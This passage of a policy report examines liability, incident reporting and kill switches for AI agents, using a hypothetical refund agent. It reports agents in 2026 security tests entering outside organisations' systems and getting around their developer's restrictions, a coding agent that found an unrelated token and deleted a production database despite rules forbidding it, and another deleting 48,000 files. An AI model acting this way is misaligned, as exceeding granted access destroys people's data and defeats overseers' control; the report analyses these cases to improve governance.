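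This is a sensible way to divide a loss between a developer and a deployer, but Herbosch admits that developers can't fully predict their own systems, so they can't warn deployers of every limit. His proposal also assumes that the law recognises the victim's loss, which it often doesn't when the harm is purely financial.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, warned a US Senate subcommittee that hacking law is badly suited to agents, though he agreed that they do not act independently of their creators. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute, applies to a person who "intentionally" gains access to a computer without authorisation. If an engineer gives an agent an innocent task and the agent breaks into another company's server, nobody may have intended the break-in. AB 316 would not help the victim, because it removes a defence and the victim would still have to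 prove intent. The victim could claim negligence instead, but might not win if the only harm was lost money.

Existing law seems hardest to apply when several companies' agents act together. Srinivasan (*Berkeley Technology Law Journal* blog, 2026) describes one company's coordinating agent handing work to a second company's agent, which calls a third company's agent. No person chose this combination. Product liability rules for components assume that somebody selected the parts in advance, and the rule that makes employers liable for their employees assumes that somebody authorised the work. Rules for dividing fault among several wrongdoers require evidence of what each contributed, which few such systems record.

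Srinivasan also criticises AB 316 for not specifying which of the three companies loses the defence. This seems too pessimistic, since the law bars the defence for every defendant that developed, modified or used the AI. The bigger problem is that each company can still blame the other two. Srinivasan proposes verifiable identities for agents, mandatory records of every hand-over between them, and a rule for dividing the loss. One version of that rule would presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. That would give an injured person somebody to sue and give the developer a reason to keep good records.

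The Regulatory Review reports that Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose placing legal duties directly on AI agents, without making them legal persons. Developers of agents for high-stakes work would have to make them refuse to break the law, even when breaking it would benefit their users. The agent still couldn't pay compensation, so these duties would mainly serve as a standard for judging its developer.

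### How contracts and insurance move the loss

Companies in the chain usually decide in advance who will bear a loss. In an indemnity, one company promises to cover certain of the other's losses. A liability cap limits what one company can owe the other, often to the fees paid over the previous 12 months. Suppliers also commonly exclude liability for lost profits and refuse to guarantee that a model's output is accurate. Duane Morris's lawyers advise employers to review their suppliers' warranties and indemnities, and their own rights to audit the software.

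These clauses normally bind only the companies that agreed to them. The retailer can't defend itself against a customer's claim by citing its contract with the platform company. The EU's product liability rules also do not let a manufacturer limit an injured person's rights by contract. The retailer could try to exclude liability in its own terms of sale, but consumer law in many countries invalidates unfair terms.

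An indemnity also protects its holder only if the company that gave it can pay. A small start-up that rents an agent to a large retailer may promise to cover more than it could ever afford, so the retailer should ask whether the start-up has insurance.

Insurers have begun to treat AI as a separate risk. Older business policies seldom mention it, so it can be unclear whether they cover an agent's mistake. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wordings many US insurers use, introduced optional general liability clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. Other companies sell cover specifically for AI. The Canadian firm Armilla launched a policy with Lloyd's of London underwriters in 2025 that pays for certain claims when an AI system performs worse than expected, and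 the start-up AIUC links insurance for agents to an outside audit.

A policy that covered an agent last year may exclude it now, so a deployer needs to check its renewal documents. Insurance would also do little for ordinary refund mistakes, because liability policies generally do not pay debts a company owes under its own contracts, and they do not reimburse money its agent gave away.

### A wrongly refused refund

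Suppose a customer of the example retailer reports a broken €60 kettle nine days after delivery. The refund agent refuses the refund because it has the delivery date as 45 days ago. The platform company wrote the connection to the retailer's order system, so the platform company is the application developer for that part.

The customer claims under the returns policy from the retailer, which deployed the agent. The order confirmation, the refusal and a photograph of the kettle should be enough evidence. In the EU, consumer law also makes the seller responsible for faulty goods, though the customer may have to accept a repair or replacement first. The customer doesn't need the agent's logs or an explanation of why it got the date wrong.

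A claim against the platform company would probably fail. The customer has no contract with it, has lost only money, and has suffered no damage that the Product Liability Directive recognises. A claim against the model developer would face the same obstacles, and the model may have applied the policy correctly to a false date. For a loss of this kind, the deployer is in practice the only party the customer can recover the money from.

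Whether the retailer can pass on its costs depends on where the error arose. If the order system had the wrong date, or an employee mistyped the returns window, the retailer pays. If the platform's connection changed the date, the retailer can claim against the platform company under their contract if its log shows the date before and after the change. If the model received the right date but did not use it, the retailer still has to claim against the platform company, because it has no contract with the model developer. The platform company can try to recover its costs from the model developer, probably under terms that promise very little about accuracy.

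Now suppose a faulty update to that connection makes the agent refuse 170 valid requests a day for 30 days. The retailer owes 5,100 customers a total of €306,000. But it would have owed them this money anyway, so it can't recover the refunds from the platform company. Its own loss is mainly the cost of deciding the cases again, about €12,750 for 340 hours of work at four minutes per case.

Losses from wrong payments, however, could exceed the contract's liability cap. If the platform's fault made the agent pay €200 on all 2,000 requests, as on the worst day described earlier, the retailer would lose about €298,000. With fees of €5,000 a month and a cap of 12 months' fees, it could recover at most €60,000 and would bear the other €238,000. A daily limit in the payment tool would protect the retailer better than the contract does.

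### Does liability change conduct?

A wrongful refusal saves the retailer €60. If the customer enforces the claim, the retailer pays the €60 plus its costs, *c*. If a share *s* of wrongly refused customers do so, the average cost of a wrongful refusal is *s*(60 + *c*), and the retailer gains from its mistakes unless *s* is at least 60 / (60 + *c*). If *c* is €120 in fees and staff time, a third of these customers would have to enforce their claims to remove the gain. If only 2% did, *c* would have to be €2,940, far more than a dispute over a kettle is likely to cost. The calculation leaves out lost customers, which may worry the retailer more than legal claims.

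In 2020, Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of malpractice liability and found that most showed no association between greater legal risk and better care. Herbosch compares AI cases with malpractice cases, so this finding suggests that the threat of a lawsuit may do less to prevent mistakes than his theory predicts. But companies may respond differently, because doctors usually have insurance and strong professional reasons to be careful.

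A few rulings would settle much of the dispute about who pays. If an appeals court confirmed that Workday can be an employer's agent, suppliers of recruitment tools across much of the US would have to plan for being sued directly. A judgment under AB 316 could establish whether a defendant may still argue that an AI agent's behaviour was unforeseeable. Where several AI agents act together, the most useful ruling would divide a loss among companies whose logs are incomplete.

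To test whether liability changes how companies behave, researchers could compare how quickly the same company fixes two kinds of error. Wrong payments cost a retailer money immediately, whereas wrong refusals cost it money only if someone enforces the claim. If companies fixed the causes of wrong payments within days but left the causes of wrong refusals for months, and this gap narrowed after a group action became possible, liability would be the likely reason it narrowed.

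Insurers could also provide evidence, because they will eventually have records of which customers had spending limits, audits or human review and which made claims. Companies that adopt these controls may already be more careful, so the best evidence would come from an insurer that required a control for some policyholders before others. AB 316 is a less promising test because it abolished a defence that no one is known to have used successfully.

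## Who must report an incident, to whom and how fast

Incident reports let customers claim for mistakes they might not otherwise know about, and help suppliers find and correct faults. Most people agree that somebody should report an agent's serious failures, but they disagree about which failures are serious enough and whether a demanding law would uncover more faults or give companies a reason to stop looking for them.

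### What counts as an incident

So far, this report has used "incident" to include near misses, in which an agent almost causes harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares definitions and finds that policymakers mostly count only harm that has happened, whereas some public databases also count near misses. The last column of the table below applies each definition to the 300 customers whom the invented retailer's agent wrongly refused a refund.

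| Definition | Near misses | 300 wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, "incident" | Included | Probably included |
| OECD, "AI incident" | Excluded | Unclear; perhaps harm to property |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Excluded | Excluded |
| California and New York, "critical safety incident" | One narrow kind included | Excluded |

Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The retailer could honestly report either one faulty update or 300 wrongful refusals, so comparing two companies' totals means little unless both companies count incidents the same way.

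A report also depends on somebody noticing the failure. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. The signs may be split between companies, with the retailer receiving the complaints while the platform company sees the software errors. Other high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely used system for collecting them.

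### Four audiences

| Audience | What triggers a report | Who sends it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers and the board | A fault that affects more than a set number of people, costs more than the sign-off allowed or gets past a safeguard | Whoever finds it tells the duty manager; the agent's owner tells the board | What happened, how many people it affected, whether it is continuing and who is dealing with it |
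| The supplier | A fault that may lie in the platform or the model | The engineer who runs the agent | Times, software versions and log extracts, with customers' details removed |
| The people harmed | A wrong decision or a leak that affects them | The deployer, which knows who they are | What went wrong, what the deployer has done about it and how to object |
| Regulators | Whatever the law specifies | The company that the law names | The facts that the law or an official form requires |

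A deployer mostly has to arrange the first three kinds of report itself, through its procedures and contracts. Its contract with the supplier should require each to report incidents to the other, because the supplier may already have seen the same fault at another customer.

Sidhu and colleagues found that official forms differ in the information they cover. In its templates, the European Commission asks for a product's identification number and software version, and leaves the definitive cause for a final report. The OECD asks from the start about causes such as human error, and about how autonomous the system was. The Commission also asks mainly about harm to users, which would suit a faulty chatbot better than an agent that breaks into another company's servers.

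Sidhu and colleagues propose a form that a company submits in stages, marking dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. That seems right for agents, because on the first day the retailer may know that refusals have doubled but not why. The researchers offer the form as a starting point and have not tested it in use.

### The legal duties

AI laws require reports only about high-risk systems or the most powerful models. Data protection and financial rules apply whether a person or an agent made the mistake.

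| Rule | Trigger | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Provider | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement across several member states |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Serious incident that the deployer identifies | Deployer | The provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authority | Immediately |
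| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident involving a frontier model | Frontier developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same | Frontier developer | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Breach of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | The organisation that decides how the data are used | Data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk to them is high | 72 hours for the authority; "without undue delay" for people |
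| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Major IT incident at a financial firm | The firm | Its financial supervisor | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and at most 24 after noticing it; fuller reports later |

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The Act's duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027 for the uses it lists, such as recruitment. From then, a deployer must file the report required of providers if it can't reach the provider or has itself become the provider.

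California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same way. The definition covers three kinds of actual harm: death or injury after someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, even if no harm results, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

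AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A retailer that rents a model has no duty under SB 53. A developer's report needs to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

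The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same 24-hour rule, but its main deadline starts at a different point. The 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has, which makes it harder to gain time by delaying that determination. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

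In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's 72-hour reporting deadline to 96 hours and requiring a report to the authority only when the risk to people is high. A deployer should therefore check which version is in force when it writes its procedures.

### Failures that no listed law covers

At an ordinary retailer, whether an outside authority hears about a failure depends much more on its type than on its cost:

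| Failure | Report to an authority under these laws |
|---|---|
| An agent emails one customer's address and order to another | GDPR, unless a risk is unlikely |
| An agent permanently deletes customers' accounts | GDPR, because losing personal data is also a breach |
| A recruitment agent unlawfully rejects older applicants | EU AI Act, from December 2027 |
| The refund agent refuses 300 valid claims | None |
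| The refund agent pays out €400,000 in a day | None |
| An agent deletes the retailer's product catalogue | None |
| The refund agent requests €900 and the payment tool blocks it | None |

The retailer may still have to report a loss to its insurer, and its policy probably sets a deadline for doing so. If the retailer is listed on a stock exchange, it may also have to tell investors about a very large loss. But no AI regulator would learn about the last four failures unless the retailer reported them voluntarily or somebody complained.

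### The 2026 test incidents

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents had entered outside organisations' systems during security tests. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compiles most of the dates below from the companies' reports and statements. Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

| Date in 2026 | Who knew and who published |
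|---|---|
| January | A prototype of Anthropic's Claude is involved in an incident that the company finds only months later |
| May | Google's Gemini enters three organisations' systems during a test by the evaluator Irregular |
| 26 May | By this date, an OpenAI team has seen agents get internet access they should not have |
| 27 June | OpenAI's monitoring detects more suspicious activity, but the test continues |
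| 10–13 July | OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and connects it to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the January incident and says it has told the parties affected |
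| September | Google confirms the May incidents to reporters and says the organisations know |

According to KQED, Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" the industry had been predicting. It did not yet know whether the attack had exposed customers' data. The public had Hugging Face's description of the attack for five days before learning which company's agents were responsible.

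OpenAI published one day after it understood what had happened, but there had been a longer delay inside the company. Its staff had seen unauthorised access 45 days before the agents reached Hugging Face, and its monitoring had detected a further sign 13 days before. If those observations had reached someone who understood their significance, the company might have stopped the tests in time. A legal deadline of 15 days or 72 hours from discovery would not have fixed this, because the failure was in reporting to managers.

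A report can miss incidents if the search behind it is incomplete. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test sessions but left some out, so the company did not discover a fourth incident, from January, until later. Google reportedly did not publish at first because it judged that the three organisations had suffered no damage. That judgement may have been correct, but Google was assessing an incident that its own model had caused.

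Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under California's law, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had already explained why the law might not apply. Nobody had died or been injured, and the financial damage was far below $1 billion. That left only the deception category, which applies only if all its conditions are met. The models had got around OpenAI's restrictions, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this, and it was even harder to show that catastrophic risk had risen.

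The gap was partly deliberate. An amendment to SB 53 limited some kinds of incident to those that result in actual harm, according to a California Assembly committee analysis (2025). OpenAI has since asked California for a tougher law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In November 2026 the state published recommendations that include wider incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

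### Wide or narrow duties

Supporters of wide reporting want authorities and other companies to learn about a fault before it does serious harm. Sidhu and colleagues note that harms can look insignificant one at a time but be severe in total, as with the refund agent's €60 mistakes. Arnold and Llerena object to making a company establish deception or catastrophic risk before it has to report, because the report is supposed to provide the facts needed to judge whether either was present. They would require a report when an event is unexpected, reveals advanced capabilities in a dangerous field or exposes a failed safeguard.

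The test incidents give this argument some support. Tests of both Claude and Gemini went wrong in environments that unintentionally had internet access. A quick warning from either company might have led others to check their own test environments. Anthropic's first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, which suggests that one company's disclosure can lead another to look for similar problems, though the dates alone don't prove it.

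The obvious objection to reporting every wrong decision is that the authority could easily miss an important report among the rest. If the retailer had to report each of its 20 or so wrong decisions a day, it would send about 7,300 reports a year. A thousand companies with similar agents would send 7.3 million, and an authority that spent four minutes on each would need nearly 290 full-time staff.

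Reporting also carries legal risk. A report may help a customer sue or a regulator open an investigation, as the FTC has done with AI developers since the test incidents. Arnold and Llerena add that a company volunteering information attracts more scrutiny than a competitor that stays silent.

Concealment is harder to deal with, because the easiest way to avoid reporting an incident is never to discover it. Arnold and Llerena give the example of a law that requires a company to report only what it finds in its risk assessments, but sets no minimum standard for them. A company could comply with that law and still report less by doing fewer assessments or doing them badly.

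These objections mostly concern long reports on single events, written under threat of punishment. A broad reporting duty could be less demanding. The retailer could send a short notice of any fault that affects more than 100 people and a quarterly count of smaller errors, and write detailed reports only for serious harm. Arnold and Llerena propose a similar system for AI developers, who would send a simple notice while still containing an incident, a fuller account later, and anonymous or combined reports for less urgent events.

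A wider reporting law does little for a state office that can't sort the reports it receives or pass them to someone with the power to act. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, treats how incident information is sorted as one of the choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

### Protection for staff who raise concerns

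Outsiders often depend on employees to learn about incidents that a company has not reported. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, points out that the Californian law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report dangers, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The Assembly's analysis records that legislators removed protection for contractors, although contractors often do the testing. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. New York's law has no whistleblower protection, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

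Companies can offer more than the law requires. Sidhu and colleagues examined the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found that only four clearly described how staff can escalate concerns or blow the whistle. The others may have internal channels that they don't publish.

The retailer's staff are better protected if they work in the EU. The Whistleblower Directive covers reports about breaches of consumer and data protection law, and it protects contractors and former employees as well as current staff. Companies with at least 50 workers must provide a confidential internal reporting channel. The directive would probably protect a refund clerk who reports that the company is knowingly ignoring wrongful refusals, but it might not protect one who only thinks the agent is badly designed. The retailer should therefore promise not to punish anyone who reports a fault in good faith,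 and should thank people who report near misses.

### 300 wrongly refused customers

Suppose on Monday a faulty update from the platform company makes the refund agent refuse an extra 300 valid claims, worth €18,000 in all. On Tuesday at 10 a.m. the finance reviewer finds about 16 wrong decisions in the daily sample of 100, instead of the usual one.

The reviewer tells the duty manager at once, without waiting to learn the cause. The duty manager has staff take over refusals and tells the head of customer service and the platform company by noon. The first message need only say that the agent is refusing valid claims, that the problem seems to have begun on Monday, and that nobody knows why yet. Because the fault affected more than 100 people, the head of customer service also sends the board a note that day and a full account once the cause is known.

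The retailer must then find out which refusals were wrong. The agent normally refuses about 314 requests a day, so staff must decide about 614 requests again. At four minutes each, that takes 41 hours, or one day for six people, and customers can hear the outcome by Thursday.

The retailer should tell customers that its software refused their claims by mistake and that the money is on its way to their cards. It should pay without asking them to apply again, because if only half of them replied, it would keep €9,000 that it owes.

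No law in the table requires a report to an authority about the refusals. But someone must check on Tuesday whether the same update showed any customer another person's details. If it did, and the breach could put people at risk, the retailer would have 72 hours to report it after becoming aware of it.

The report to the platform company may be the most valuable. If 40 other retailers of the same size installed the update, 12,000 more customers may have lost a total of €720,000. Some of those retailers may check only a few cases a month. The platform company can warn all of them the same day. An authority that received 41 reports, each describing 300 refusals, might take weeks to see that they had the same cause.

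### What would show that reporting reduces repeat failures

Sidhu and colleagues stress that incident reports reduce risk only if someone analyses them and changes something. The number of reports is a poor measure of success, because a good reporting system will usually raise it at first. A better measure is how often the same cause produces another failure, relative to the number of decisions the agents make.

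With little effort, the retailer could keep Monday's 300 requests as a permanent test, add the cases from every later incident, and run them all after each update. If old failures keep coming back, the reports are not leading to lasting repairs.

A platform company could run a stronger test by introducing same-day fault warnings for one group of customers before another, while fixing the faults equally fast for both. For each fault found at one customer, it would check the other customers' logs to see whether the fault harmed anyone there in the next 90 days. It would need the logs because customers who receive warnings will also notice and report more. If the warnings cut the share of faults that recurred from 20% to 10%, the company would need about 200 faults in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

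The new state laws will provide much weaker evidence. California's Office of Emergency Services must report on critical safety incidents every year from January 2027, and New York's office from January 2028, but both will publish only anonymous, combined information. The laws cover so few developers and set such a high threshold that there may be almost no incidents to count. Even if there are some, readers will not be able to tell whether two incidents had the same cause unless the offices record causes consistently and publish how often each recurs.

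## Who can stop the process and what happens next

After the retailer's reviewer reports a run of wrongful refusals, somebody still has to stop the agent, and somebody has to answer the customers who keep writing in. Practitioners want the power to stop an agent, and one governance specialist interviewed for *Agentic Explainability at Scale* asked, "Where's the kill switch in the chain?" But a kill switch is little use if an agent can finish doing damage before anyone uses it, and stopping an agent hastily can also cause damage.

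### Five things people call stopping

| Action | What it ends | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one task | Work on one customer's request | Every other request |
| Halt the agent | The model's planning and new tool calls | Payments in the bank's queue, scheduled emails, other agents that already have instructions |
| Revoke its credentials | New calls under that login, whoever makes them | Calls already accepted, and any other login the agent can find |
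| Switch off the business process | All automatic refunds | Customers' requests, and the retailer's duty to pay valid ones |
| Rollback | Nothing; it restores the state before the agent acted | The agent itself, unless someone has halted it first |

Stopping an agent partway through a task can leave inconsistent records. Suppose the refund agent is stopped after it has refunded a customer for a kettle but before it has marked the order as refunded. When it restarts, it may treat the claim as unpaid and pay it again.

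Revoking an agent's credentials is more reliable than halting the agent, because the payment tool then rejects every call made with that login, including calls from a second copy of the agent. But revoking them also cuts off any other software that shares the login, and it works only if the company knows every credential the agent can reach.

Some actions are beyond any of these controls. The retailer can't unsend an email, and it would need luck to recover money from a fraudster. If its agent has asked a courier's agent to collect a broken kettle, the retailer has to ask the courier to cancel, because it no longer has what Reid and colleagues call "unilateral reach".

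### PocketOS: nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The fullest account of its accident is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which its founder, Crane, posted on X the following day.

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging (test) environment. It encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it could also delete production data. The agent sent a single command, which Railway's system ran without requiring confirmation. The command deleted the production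 database and the backups on the same volume in about nine seconds.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell PocketOS whether the data were recoverable, and the newest backup PocketOS could use was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild the records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

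Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the data was recovered. Railway keeps disaster backups on separate storage, and its team restored the database from them in about an hour, according to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses*. A usable copy apparently existed all through that Saturday, but establishing that Railway could restore it took longer than the restoration itself.

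Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway's dashboard already delayed such deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the interface the agent used deleted immediately. Railway has since added the delay there too. The two companies disagree about the token. Crane complained that every Railway token has full powers, while Abdelwahab replied that narrower ones existed but that the set-up process made the broadest one the easiest to create.

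Crane also asked the agent for an explanation, and it listed the rules it had broken. That list is weak evidence of why the agent acted. But PocketOS's written project rules did forbid destructive commands, and they did not stop the agent.

### Knight Capital: 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker whose trades made up about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its order router, conventional software with no AI, lost the firm more than $460 million. The details below come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which settled an investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the SEC's findings.

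In the days before, a technician had copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one, and nobody checked. The eighth server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that switched it on. The function split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once they had filled it. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the filled shares, and had never retested the rest. When the market opened, the server kept sending orders. It made 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back.

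Knight had warnings an hour and a half before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but their monitoring screen did not display the account's limit, lagged when volume was high and could not block an order.

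Knight had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance on when to disconnect it from the market, so engineers looked for the fault while it kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to run the old function too. The loss nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

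### What a stop control could have done

At PocketOS, one command did all the damage, so halting the agent after it had sent that command would have changed nothing. A token with fewer permissions could have prevented the deletion, and a 48-hour delay before the deletion took effect would have made it trivial to undo.

Knight lost an average of about $10 million per minute of trading. If the loss built up evenly, which is only a rough assumption, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million. Acting on the emails before 9:30 would have prevented the loss.

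An automatic limit would have done better than even a very quick person. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. At that morning's average pace, the position would have passed $2 million in about a second. Knight evidently knew how to build such a control, because some strategies in one of its trading groups already shut down automatically when they passed their limits.

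Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that rate, a user who stopped it after ten seconds would have saved about nine tenths of the files but still lost more than 4,000.

### The loss formula

For a fault that repeats, the loss is roughly:

**loss = actions per hour × loss per action × hours to detect, decide and stop**

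Suppose the hypothetical refund agent malfunctions at night and pays the €200 limit on every request. It usually handles about 83 requests an hour, so the €8,000 alert described earlier would go off after about half an hour.

| | Duty manager must get permission | Duty manager may stop the agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Decide | 2 hours | 10 minutes |
| Stop | 1 hour, to find someone with administrator rights | 5 minutes, with a switch in the payment tool |
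| Total | 3.5 hours | 45 minutes |
| Paid out | about €58,000 | €12,500 |

The retailer would have owed customers about €15,000 of the €58,000 anyway, so its true loss in the slow case is about €43,000. More than half of the time saved comes from changing who may decide, which requires no new software.

The retailer could also make the payment tool suspend itself when refunds reach €8,000 in an hour. That would end the malfunction after 40 payments, even if the duty manager was asleep. The threshold would have to be higher during a sale, when genuine refunds might reach it.

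An agent needs automatic limits when it could lose more than the company can bear before a person can stop it. If the retailer can tolerate a €20,000 loss and needs 45 minutes to stop the agent, a human stop is enough only while losses stay below about €27,000 an hour. The malfunction above loses about €17,000 an hour, so a person could stop it in time. But if a fraudster's script submitted 10,000 false claims an hour, the agent could pay out €2 million an hour, or €1.5 million before the duty manager's stop took effect.

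The formula also has a minimum, which is the loss from one action. PocketOS lost its database to a single action, so a faster response could not have reduced the damage. Organisations can limit the damage from actions like that only by preventing them or being able to undo them.

Payment limits are useless against the faulty update that made the agent refuse 300 valid claims in a day, because the agent was paying out too little. That fault cost customers about €750 an hour, and only someone who noticed the refusals could end it.

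### What trading rules require

Regulators have required limits and stop controls for automated trading for years. The US rule that Knight broke, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker's systems to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders with an abnormal price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must keep its financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control" and review them at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify annually that they comply. SEC staff say the rule covers all orders, whether a trader or a computer enters them.

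EU rules on stopping automated trading go further. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a trading firm to have a "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders, and to know which algorithm and which trader or client is behind each order. *Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, explains that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all these orders, though firms don't need a single button. Another provision of the regulation requires a trading system to disable itself after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Alerts must appear within five seconds.

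An AI agent that trades shares may well fall under the EU's algorithmic trading rules already. JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* notes that trading generally counts as algorithmic if an algorithm sets any one parameter of an order, even when people intervene.

Much of this would suit the refund agent, although no trading rule applies to it. Software can compare payments with a limit, as it can orders. The retailer could cancel payments that the bank has not yet made, and the payment tool could lock after a third refund to the same customer until a named person unlocks it. The requirement of exclusive control is also useful to copy, because the retailer would then set the limits itself instead of accepting the platform company's defaults.

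The rules fit a general-purpose agent less well. Trading orders are similar and leave through a few known connections, whereas a coding agent can run almost any command. The one at PocketOS also used a connection that nobody had meant it to have. Counting its commands would not have helped, because there was only one. The kill function cancels only unexecuted orders, so a similar function could stop deletions only if the system delayed them, as Railway's now does. A company with such agents would need to sort actions by whether they can be reversed, which is harder than setting a maximum price.

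Yearly certification has a discouraging record. In March 2012, five months before the accident, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate saying only that the firm had "processes" to comply. Eight senior employees had signed a report with a similar error, and all believed that Knight complied. Its reviews had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering how the router might malfunction. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* reports that US examiners still find brokers that fail to document their annual review or let a trading platform set their limits. If the retailer's chief executive certifies anything about the refund agent, it should be a number, such as the most the agent can pay out before something blocks it.

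### Who stops, who takes over and who restarts

Stopping the refund agent causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, so many people should be able to do it. The duty manager, the engineer on call and the finance reviewer could each use the switch in the payment tool without asking permission or having administrator rights on the platform. In EU trading firms, compliance staff must either have access to the kill function or be able at all times to contact someone who does.

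At night the retailer needs a named person on call, a deputy, and an emergency contact at the platform company, with a response time set in the contract. Crane alerted Railway through a public post on X. EU trading firms must periodically test whether staff with enough authority can reach each other out of hours, and this is a sensible rule for anyone whose agent runs overnight.

Somebody also has to do the agent's job. If the retailer follows the fallback in its sign-off and moves three clerks to refunds, each can decide about 100 requests a day, and the queue grows by 1,700 a day. The clerks also have to remember how to do the work, and IMDA warns that staff who rely on agents can lose their skills, which threatens business continuity. Having clerks decide some ordinary requests every week would keep them in practice.

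Restarting the agent should be harder than stopping it. The head of customer service, who signed off on the agent, should approve the restart once an engineer has shown that the cause is known, that the repaired agent passes its tests and that the log matches the bank statement. A long queue does not justify skipping these checks. The agent should return with a lower payment limit and receive the backlog in batches, because a three-day backlog would normally produce more than €250,000 in genuine refunds, enough to set off every limit at once.

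### When stopping does harm

A trading firm that switches off its algorithms may be left with half-completed trades in a falling market. EU rules therefore require firms to be able to shut a system down without creating disorderly trading, and ESMA recommends doing so gradually. People under pressure can also make a fault worse by changing things they don't yet understand, as happened during Knight's repair.

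This objection is weak for the refund agent. If the duty manager stops the agent for two hours over a false alarm, staff have about 167 requests to decide, which takes 11 hours and costs around €420. Waiting an hour to make sure costs about €12,400 if the alarm is real. The duty manager should therefore stop the agent if there is even a 3% chance that it is overpaying.

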